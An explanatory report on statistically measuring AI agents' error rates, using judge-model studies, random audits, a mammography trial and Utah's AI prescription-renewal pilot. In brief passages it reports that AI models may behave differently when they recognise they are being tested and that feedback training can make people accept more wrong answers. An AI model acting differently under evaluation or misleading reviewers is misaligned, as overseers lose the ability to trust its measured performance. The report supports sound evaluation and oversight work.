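An evaluator with only one AI judge may ask it the same question several times and treat the responses as if they came from several judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) examines this practice. Seven openly available models judged whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three sets of instructions, for 52,500 judgments in total. Human annotators had already labelled the same answers.

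The standard latent class model for such data counts how many of the ten judgments accept each answer. It assumes that the judge accepts every wrong answer with one fixed probability and every right answer with another, and that each repetition is a fresh draw. But a model that accepts a particular wrong answer once will usually accept it again. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item, N judgments contain as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

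- effective number of judgments = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

When repeated judgments have a correlation of 0.8, ten of them carry as much information as 1.2 independent judgments, and no number of repetitions can raise that above 1.25. Zhang and Martinez measured correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on the 150 items split evenly between right and wrong answers, so ten judgments of those items were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

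The standard model treated this consistency as accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted it in 42 settings, one for each combination of AI judge, instructions and data set, and compared the results with the human labels. In all 42, it underestimated the judge's total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate), by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the rate calculated from the human labels.

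Their alternative is a *beta-binomial* model, which draws each item's probability of acceptance from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve's average depends on whether the answer is right, and ρ determines how widely the items vary around it. If ρ is unknown, the evaluator needs at least five judgments per item. In an example from Zhang and Martinez with four judgments per item, a judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers would produce exactly the same counts as one that accepts 38%, if the prevalence, the false rejection rate and ρ also differed.

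The new model did much better against the human labels. On the evenly split data, its 95% intervals contained the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers a judge accepts, in 19 of 21 settings. But the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with four for the standard model. An interval that wide, such as 10% to 63%, is not very useful to an evaluator.

On a second, harder data set, the intervals succeeded in only 12 of 21 settings. In seven of the nine failures, the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The model cannot represent such a judge because it assumes that judges do better than chance, which is how it rules out the mirror-image solution.

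Strong correlation also remained a problem in simulations where Zhang and Martinez knew the true error rate. With a total error rate of 25% and ten judgments per item, the beta-binomial model underestimated the total by about 2 percentage points when the correlation was 0.5, by 10 when it was 0.75 and by 19 when it was 0.9. Under the benchmark's original instructions, six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7 on the evenly split data.

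The limitation is hard to avoid because a judge that accepts an item ten times out of ten could be reliably right or reliably wrong about it, and the model can separate the two only through the assumed shape of the beta distribution. The human labels are also an imperfect check. Zhang and Martinez treat them as the truth, but they found some labels that were hard to adjudicate among the items on which the models disagreed most.

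### Using the models for sensitivity analysis

Latent class models are more useful for showing how much an estimated error rate depends on its assumptions than for producing a single rate. The evaluator calculates the agent's error rate for a range of plausible correlations between the judges' errors, rather than assuming the errors are independent, and reports all the results.

Ameur and colleagues develop a version of this for three AI judges. They limit how far the observed covariances and third moment may depart from what independence would imply, then find every success rate compatible with that limit. In one simulated example, an agent succeeded in 52.5% of its tasks, and assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%. The method gave a range containing the true rate both when it allowed for the full amount of dependence in the simulation (41.3% to 59.7%) and when it allowed for half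 of it (45.7% to 54.7%).

Ameur and colleagues say the limit has to come from human checks, separate tests on altered cases, or a range that the evaluators fixed before seeing the results. It cannot come from the same three judges' answers. If none of these sources is available, they recommend publishing the independence estimate with a curve showing how it changes, and not ranking agents on that basis. When there is money for human checks, they prefer random audits and use the judge panel only as a sensitivity analysis.

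Even a few reliable answers can make the estimates less sensitive to assumptions. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd added gold-standard results for a small percentage of cases in a follow-up, and the estimates then hardly changed with the assumed form of dependence. *Latent Class Analysis: Insights about design and analysis of schistosomiasis diagnostic studies* found that the models fit poorly when few people are infected, and concluded that researchers then need some gold-standard results. The same probably applies to agents that rarely need to refuse.

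The sensitivity analysis is enough for some decisions. If a company allows an agent to be wrong in at most 5% of cases, and its estimated error rate is above 8% at every plausible correlation, the company can keep human review without paying for further checks. In the earlier example, the estimate runs from 1.1% to 10%, so the analysis can't show whether the agent meets the 5% limit. The company should choose its range of correlations before it sees the estimates, because the agent in that example would meet the limit with a maximum correlation of 0.2 but not with a maximum of 0.5.

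## How should cases be sampled and checked before an agent is given more autonomy?

The most serious errors are usually too rare to show up in a small sample. Suppose an expert carefully checks 250 of an agent's decisions and finds no serious error. The agent's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of making none in 250 decisions.

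If an agent makes a serious error with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no serious errors are found in n cases, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for medical trials in which nobody suffers a suspected side effect. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect.

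| Cases checked, no serious error found | Upper limit if the checker catches every serious error | Upper limit if the checker catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 3,750 | 0.08% | 0.10% |

Showing that an agent's rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases in which human judges find no serious errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the exact figure as 2,995. If the judges catch only 80% of serious errors, it takes about 3,750 such cases.

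Many good agents would fail this test. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a serious error. The organisation should decide in advance what to do if a serious error appears. If it keeps testing until it has 3,000 clean cases in a row, the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's opinion. If one model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts and another to 1 in 2,000, the first is 0.77 times as likely as the second to complete a 520-prompt test without a harmful answer, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. By the same formula, the test would need about 4,600 prompts for the worse model to be one-tenth as likely as the better one to produce a clean result. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%,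 458 prompts would be enough.

Targeted tests can provide much more evidence per case. Suppose a test makes 90% of unsafe models misbehave but only 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that passing it once provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 comparison. A company could likewise test whether an agent recognises forged invoices. Such tests don't show how often the agent errs in ordinary work, because that also depends on how often forgeries arrive.

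These sample sizes also assume the cases are independent. For example, 250 claims from the same ten customers contain less information than 250 unrelated claims. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent wrongly found a difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each project as a unit lowered this to 3.5%.

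### Weighting errors by their cost

An overall error rate counts a misspelled name and a payment to the wrong person equally. Suppose one agent makes an error that does 100 units of harm in 0.5% of cases, and another makes an error that does 1 unit of harm in 5% of cases. The first agent makes a tenth as many errors but does ten times as much harm, averaging 0.5 units per case compared with 0.05 for the second.

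Errors that a check does not find can also matter more than the ones it finds. If an expert checks 1,000 decisions and finds 50 minor errors and no serious ones, the rate of serious errors could still be 0.3%. If a minor error counts as 1 unit of harm and a serious one as 100, the minor errors average 0.05 units per case, and serious errors could add 0.3 units, six times as much.

Setting a separate limit for each kind of serious error avoids having to decide whether a serious error is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a minor one, which is often hard. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* proposes this for software that reads financial documents, with limits for mistakes such as a wrong amount, a wrong currency or a missing minus sign. More limits require more cases. If seven limits must all hold with 95% confidence, the simplest correction requires about 4,900 error-free instances for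 each limit instead of 3,000, though one document can count towards several limits.

### Cases that never reach the comparison

Suppose an agent will handle 9,000 routine requests and 1,000 difficult ones, and gets 1% of the routine requests and 20% of the difficult ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 2.9%. If staff keep the difficult requests during the trial, the sample used to compare the agent with people will contain only routine requests, and even a perfect check will give an error rate of 1%. If people decide only the requests the agent escalates, and those are the difficult ones, the same check will give 20%.

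Medical researchers use the term *verification bias* for the distortion that arises when the patients whose diagnoses are verified differ from the rest. Checking only the cases where the agent and the human judge disagree creates the same problem, because it misses the errors they share. Choi and colleagues give the range of possible error rates when some cases are unchecked. For example, if an expert checks all 9,000 routine requests out of 10,000 and finds 90 errors, the other 1,000 requests could contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000 more. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, and narrowing this range would require checking some of those 1,000 requests.

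Letting the agent choose which cases a person sees is especially risky because the agent will not escalate a mistake it is confident about. Choi and colleagues asked eight models how confident they were in their answers to questions with images. All eight were overconfident on average, one of them by almost 60 percentage points.

The mix of cases can also change after the decision to give the agent more autonomy. If difficult requests rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the agent's error rate rises from 2.9% to 6.7%, even if it is no worse at either kind of request. An evaluator who has measured the error rate for each kind separately can recalculate the overall error rate for a new mix. This doesn't help if the cases within each group change too, as when the agent moves to a branch with different customers. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes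 a sepsis prediction model already in clinical use that did poorly in independent testing. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the one with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When the agent changes

Companies update agents often, and an earlier comparison may not apply to a new version. An update can change how many of a blind human judge's mistakes the agent repeats, even though it can't affect how often the judge is wrong about the same kinds of cases. Suppose the human is wrong in 10% of cases and both versions of the agent are wrong in 8%. If the old version makes the same error as the human in 2% of cases and the new one does so in 7%, disagreement falls from 14% to 4%, although the agent is wrong just as often.

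Judges who read an agent's work can also have different error rates for different agents. Li (2026) tested this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* with three AI models as judges. They judged code changes by 35 agents for 250 real software issues, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the projects' tests. The share of test-failing changes that a judge accepted varied widely between agents, and ranged from 2% to 69% when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. Judges tended to accept more failed changes from better agents, even on the same issues, perhaps because a good agent's mistakes look more convincing.

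Li then examined 20 pairs of older and newer agents. The judges' estimates of the change in success rate were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the new agent's score with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using the judge's error rates on the old agent, increased the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. The formula divides by a number whose medians for these judges were only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction greatly magnified any change in their error rates.

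In another test, GPT-6 Sol confidently preferred the worse of two customer service agents. GPT-4o's success rate, measured by the final state of the shop's database, was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. One reason was that Claude broke a policy rule in every conversation by using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The database check did not test for this, so part of the judge's apparent error came from applying a stricter standard.

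Li cites 2025 research by Wen and colleagues, which found that training a model on human feedback can make people accept more of its wrong answers. People who review an agent's work could be affected in the same way, so a reviewer's error rate on last year's agent is a poor basis for correcting this year's comparison.

A new version of the agent needs its own check, preferably on the same cases as the old version, and some checking should continue afterwards. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%, and experts check 50 random decisions a week. The experts would need six weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one serious error. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a week, it will have made about 600 serious errors by then. Introducing the update gradually would limit the number of these errors.

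An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a possibility Kaur raises for AI models. The checks should therefore use real work where possible.

### How a random audit works

A *random audit* is a careful check of cases drawn with known probabilities, including cases on which the agent and the human agreed. It corrects for selection by weighting each checked case, as in the earlier example of checking a quarter of the agreements. The steps are:

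1. List every decision that the agent would make alone, including kinds of case that people have so far kept for themselves.
2. Divide the list into groups, for example disagreements, agreements with high stakes and other agreements.
3. Choose an audit probability for each group. It can be low, but it can't be zero.
4. Draw the cases at random, and have the auditor decide each one without knowing the agent's answer, the human's answer or the group.
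5. Divide each error found by the audit probability of its group, add up the results and divide by the number of all cases.

In the following example, the auditor checks 1,000 of 10,000 cases.

| Group | Cases | Audit probability | Cases audited | Agent errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 400 | 1/2 | 200 | 60 | 120 |
| High-stakes agreements | 1,600 | 1/4 | 400 | 8 | 32 |
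| Other agreements | 8,000 | 1/20 | 400 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,000 | 72 | 232 |

The estimated error rate is 2.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 3.1%. The disagreement rate is 4%, and the unweighted error rate among the audited cases is 7.2%. To estimate the average cost of errors instead, the evaluator assigns each error its cost in step 5.

About nine tenths of the variance in this estimate comes from the 8,000 ordinary agreements, where only four errors found in the audit represent an estimated 80. Dividing 1,000 audits into about 150 disagreements, 190 high-stakes agreements and 660 ordinary agreements would give the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. An organisation that worries mostly about serious errors would still audit more high-stakes agreements.

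GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of a set of exam questions correctly. Choi and colleagues grouped its answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers to compare ways of dividing the sample among the groups. When they took equally many answers from each group, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the best possible allocation. The stated confidence didn't have to be accurate, because the researchers used it only to form the groups.

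### Combining an audit with predictions

An evaluator can improve the precision of an audit by using information about the cases that nobody audited. The method is called *augmented inverse-probability weighting*. It starts from a prediction of how likely each of the agent's decisions is to be wrong, perhaps based on an AI judge's verdict and the length of the agent's work. The audited cases then correct the predictions:

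- estimated error rate = average over all cases of [prediction + (audited / audit probability) × (actual result − prediction)]

Here "audited" is 1 for an audited case and 0 otherwise, and the actual result is 1 if the agent was wrong and 0 if it was right. If the predictions average 3% but the weighted audit shows that they are 0.7 percentage points too high, the estimate is 2.3%. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the prediction for a case never uses that case's own audit result.

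In November 2026, Ameur and colleagues compared this method with a fixed correction, which assumes that an AI judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent it grades. The fixed correction is inaccurate when agents work differently. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of successes and 90% of failures in the sample used to measure its accuracy. A new agent succeeds in 60% of its tasks, but its work is longer, and the judge recognises only 65% of its successes. The judge then accepts 43% of the agent's work, and the fixed correction estimates the agent's success rate at 47%.

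Such differences can be large. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third.

In their own partly simulated test with four agents, the fixed correction had a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points, even though it used the judge's exact average error rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points, and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

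A more detailed correction needs many labels. When the researchers divided the agents' runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools, 600 labelled runs gave enough information only about kinds that made up 21% of the new agents' work. The corrected estimate was off by an average of 18.8 points, and still by 7.7 points with 4,800 labelled runs. Auditing a random 12% of the new agents' own runs kept the error at about 2 points.

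Ameur and colleagues also compared audits with a latent class model of three AI judges. As the judges' errors became more dependent on each other, the model's average error rose from 0.85 to 3.43 percentage points. With a random audit of 10% of the runs, the average error stayed between 0.62 and 0.96 points.

The choice of audit probabilities mattered less. Auditing every run with the same probability gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation did, so a simple random sample is often good enough. But these results come mainly from simulations that treat expert labels as correct, and Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real agents with live AI judges.

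### Looking at the results before the audit ends

Organisations usually look at an audit's results before it ends. If they stop as soon as the error rate looks low enough, an ordinary 95% interval is no longer reliable, because each look is another chance to stop when the rate is low by luck. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases and recalculated the interval after every case. The ordinary interval contained the true error rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits.

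A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals designed for repeated checking. In the same simulations, it contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of the audits. It is built by assigning an imaginary gambler to each possible error rate. Each gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the results will differ from what that rate predicts. If the rate is the true one, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval contains the rates whose gamblers have less than 20 dollars. It is wider than an ordinary interval and is valid only while the agent stays the same and the cases remain independent.

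The decision to stop checking cases also depends on how likely the agent is to fail in ways nobody has seen yet. Good-Turing estimation gives the chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases checked. If six kinds have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 cases, the estimated chance is about 0.6%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The limit remains valid under repeated checking. On records of real coding sessions, it was lower than a traditional limit that is valid for only one check. The method requires a consistent way to decide whether two failures are of the same kind, and it doesn't measure how harmful a new kind would be.

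### When the auditors are wrong

A random audit removes the bias from selecting cases, but not the bias from auditors' mistakes. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues worked out the effect of these mistakes. The audit's error count includes the agent's errors that the auditor detects, plus the correct cases that the auditor wrongly marks as errors.

Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, and the auditor detects 80% of its errors but marks 1% of its correct decisions as wrong. The audit then gives an error rate of 2.6%. If the agent is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the audit gives 1.4%, almost three times the true rate.

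The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct this, but the result depends on how precisely the evaluator has measured the auditor's detection and false alarm rates. If the evaluator measures the detection rate on 50 known errors and the false alarm rate on 300 correct decisions, the 95% interval for an agent error rate of 2% would still run from about 0.6% to 3.4%, even with unlimited audits. At some point, money is better spent on testing the auditors than on more audits.

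A second expert can also recheck every decision the auditor marks as wrong, about 26 in 1,000 in the example. If this expert removes all the false alarms, 16 real errors remain, and dividing 16 by the 80% detection rate gives the correct figure of 20. One way to measure the detection rate is to plant known errors among the cases, as long as the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

### Tests, proofs and later outcomes

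Some checks don't depend on anyone's opinion of the individual decision. Running a program's tests is the most common example, but tests can be wrong or incomplete. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of code changes without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disagreed with the test result for 23% of the failed changes that most judges had accepted, and for 49% of the passing changes that most judges had rejected. Where the tests and all the judges agreed, it disagreed with only about 3% of the results. GPT-5.5 may have been wrong, but in some cases the tests seemed to require details that weren't in the issue. Even when a change passes the tests, maintainers may reject it for other reasons.

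Machine-checked proofs are stricter because a proof checker verifies every logical step. A proof that passes establishes its formal statement for all the cases it covers, but someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses what people wanted. For example, a proof that a payment program never exceeds the approved amount does not show whether the approval was right.

For most decisions, the best available check that doesn't rely on opinion is what happens later. The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how this can work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists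 would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This outcome can reveal shared errors, because a cancer that both the AI system and the radiologist missed may still appear later. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new procedure passed. It also detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, at the same specificity (98.5%). According to Sánchez, it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

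The trial is strong evidence for reducing human review because it compared whole procedures rather than opinions about individual images. It isn't evidence for removing review, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Rare outcomes also require a lot of data. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial had only about 80 to 95 interval cancers in each group, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just below the permitted 20%.

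Later outcomes are also imperfect evidence of mistakes. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. On review, radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in 69% of the earlier mammograms and considered the other 31% potentially missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases, radiologists classified 17% as clear misses and 41% as correct negatives, with the rest in between.

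Random assignment spreads the unavoidable cancers evenly between the groups on average, but these cancers can still hide a difference in the avoidable ones. If the Swiss share applied to the Swedish control group, about 0.55 of its 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women would have been potential misses. A 20% increase in interval cancers would add 0.35 per 1,000. If all the added cancers were potential misses, the number of potential misses would rise by 64%, while the increase in total interval cancers would still be within the trial's margin.

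Measured outcomes may also leave out some kinds of harm. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer. In other settings, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If an agent refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the customer would have repaid it, so a lender who looks only at defaults will favour an agent that refuses too often.

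Finally, outcomes can arrive after the system has changed. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and reported on interval cancers in January 2026. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the trial used version 1.7 of its AI system, and version 2.1 gives the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% compared with 45.0%). In MASAI, the highest score determined which mammograms two radiologists read, so the update could change how the whole procedure works. An organisation that relies on outcomes will often evaluate a version it no longer uses, so it needs random audits of the current one in the meantime.

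## What do the figures from Utah's AI prescription pilot support?

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI agent renew prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs the agent. The state plans to reduce physicians' checks of the agent's decisions in stages, and one measure it tracks is how often the physicians agree with the agent.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label of the current medicine. The agent looks up which prescriptions pharmacies have filled for the patient and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. The trial is legal because the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in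 2024, can adjust existing rules for a limited, supervised period, as the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

### Three phases of review

The rules for review are in Schedule B, part 3C, of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
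|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

According to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. But the figure in the agreement is 250 patients in total, as it is in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in the journal *JAMA Health Forum*. The agreement's list of about 190 permitted drugs has at least nine classes, so 250 per class would mean at least 2,250 prescriptions. A total of 250 patients would average little more than one patient per drug.

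Sources also differ on how many decisions are reviewed in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. The agreement requires a review of every decision, and an April 2026 letter from the state describes a clinician reviewing each prescription soon after it is issued. The 10% figure probably belongs to the third phase, although the office can amend the rules in writing.

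Part 3C sets no numerical threshold for moving from one phase to the next. For phase one it names three measures: the share of eligible requests that the agent approves, the rate of agreement between physicians and the agent, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. None of these is an error rate, and the first would rise if the agent became less careful. The state's letter requires "consistent safety" before phase two but doesn't define it. The office could therefore see the agreement rate before deciding what rate is high enough.

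### The figures from the first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

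If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, these percentages fill all four cells of the comparison. For every 1,000 requests:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent recommends renewal** | 655 | 65 |
| **Agent escalates** | 87 | 193 |

The agent and the first physician agree on 848 of 1,000 requests, or about 85%. Chance agreement is 61%, so kappa is about 0.61. An agent that renewed everything would have matched the physicians on 74% of requests, with a kappa of 0. Doctronic's agent therefore distinguishes, at least roughly, between requests physicians would renew and requests they would question.

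The headline figure of 91% doesn't show how many of the doubtful requests the agent caught. Physicians wanted more information on 258 of the 1,000 requests, and the agent had recommended renewal for 65 of those. If the first physician was always right, the agent missed about a quarter of the requests it should have flagged. But some of those 65 may have been fine to renew, since one careful doctor can ask for a blood test that another would skip.

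The review's design and sample size limit what these figures can show. The physicians worked for Doctronic. They also knew what the agent had decided, because their task was to approve its renewals or assess its escalations, and this knowledge probably raised agreement. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and the published accounts give percentages without the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the 91% would be based on 180 recommended renewals and have a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 95%.

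The number of patients could be smaller still. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Requests from the same patient are not independent cases.

### Where the 97% comes from

The state also reported a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician considered appropriate. When the first physician wanted more information about a recommended renewal, a second looked at the case. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post, leads with the 97% figure and concludes that the results look "very reasonable".

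The second physician read only the 9% of cases to which the first had objected, and overruled two thirds of those objections. This procedure, called discrepant resolution, could raise the 91% agreement rate but not lower it. Deciding the objections by coin toss would have raised it to about 95.5%.

Nobody has published data on how second physicians would judge the 91% of renewals that the first physicians approved. The table shows how much the results depend on those judgments. All figures are shares of the renewals that the agent recommended.

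| Share of first approvals that a second physician would question | At least one physician approves | Second physician agrees with the agent | Both physicians approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 3.3% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| 6.6% | 97% | 91% | 85% |
| 10% | 97% | 88% | 82% |

If second physicians questioned 6.6% of the approvals, they would agree with the agent 91% of the time, and the gain from the second reading would disappear. That rate is quite plausible, because it is what we would see if the second physicians were exactly as demanding as the first. They would then question 9% of all the recommended renewals, including the 3% that both physicians questioned and another 6% that the first had approved. That 6% is 6.6% of the 91% that the first physicians approved.

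The second reading also makes the agent appear more cautious. Judged against the first physician's decisions, it was too cautious on 87 requests in 1,000 and not cautious enough on 65. After the second reading, only about 22 of the 65 remain, so the agent appears to err toward caution about four times as often as toward risk. But the published figures include no second reading of the 87, and another physician might have found some of those escalations sensible.

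### Do clinicians agree with the agent as often as with each other?

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the agent "as often as they agree with each other". The slides give no figures or method. Measuring this properly would require at least two physicians to judge the same requests independently, including requests that the first physician approved.

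The May figures limit how wrong the claim could be. Both physicians questioned 3% of the recommended renewals, and both would have approved at most 91%, so two physicians could agree with each other on at most 94%. The first physician agreed with the agent on 91%, so the agent's agreement rate for recommended renewals is at most three points lower than the rate between physicians. If second physicians would question more than 3.3% of the first physicians' approvals, the agent's rate is higher. The claim may well be true for these requests.

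No similar limit applies to the escalated requests, where physicians agreed with the agent only 69% of the time. Shared mistakes can also help an agent meet a human baseline. The pilot had an obvious source of such mistakes, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered.

### What neither the agent nor the reviewer may know

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) compares the pharmacy record the agent uses with the full record a patient's doctor keeps. The pharmacy record shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but it doesn't reliably include laboratory values, blood pressure, new diagnoses, allergic reactions or notes from a recent hospital stay.

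Suppose a hospital doctor stopped a patient's blood pressure drug last week because the patient's kidneys were failing. The old prescription may still appear active in the pharmacy record. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the agent will probably recommend renewal. A physician who reads the agent's summary will probably approve it, and the case will then count towards the 91%.

The memorandum's defence is that other prescribers often know no more than this. Emergency doctors and telehealth services frequently lack the patient's full record. In a busy practice, a covering doctor may approve a queue of renewals with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill from their own records without a doctor's authorisation. These comparisons concern only relative error and don't show how often the agent renews a drug that the patient should no longer take.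 The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It adds that a full record is most informative in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

The office decided not to require access to a patient's full record for renewal, partly because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

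The same document shows how a comparison can miss a mistake in the rules. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, was on the list of permitted medicines when the pilot began, even though clinical experts had reviewed the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about several drugs. The office then proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs, and adding extra questions, tests or appointments for certain blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. Flecainide renewals that followed the list would have counted as agreements, and outside doctors found the risk by questioning the list.

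### The company's earlier study

In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic supported the application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz were among its authors. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts then reviewed the visits where the two diagnoses differed and judged the agent better than the clinician in 36.1% of them.

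The second figure means that the agent's error rate is within 0.8 percentage points of the clinicians', not that it is 0.8%. If the clinicians' treatment plans were wrong in 5% of visits, for example, the agent's were wrong in 4.2% to 5.8%, by the range from the section on disagreement rates.

The two matching rates also make it doubtful that treatments were compared strictly. In at least 18% of visits, the agent and the clinician gave different diagnoses but matching treatment plans. This can happen in urgent care, where rest and fluids suit many minor illnesses, but it suggests that a plan could match without the agent having understood the patient's problem.

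Like the second readings in Utah, the expert review covered only disagreements. The experts examined roughly 95 mismatched diagnoses but not the 405 or so that matched. Their result also does not show whether the agent or the clinician was better overall, because the proposal omits how often the clinician was superior. The agent was superior in about 35 visits, or 7% of the 500. It could have been anywhere from seven percentage points ahead, if the remaining mismatches were all ties, to about five behind, if the clinician was superior in all of them.

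Even a complete review would be weak evidence about prescription renewals, because diagnosing a new complaint in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days.

### The medical board's objections and the state's replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that they had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that each renewal requires a clinical judgment about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

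The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The response also invites the board to examine the agreement rates as they come in.

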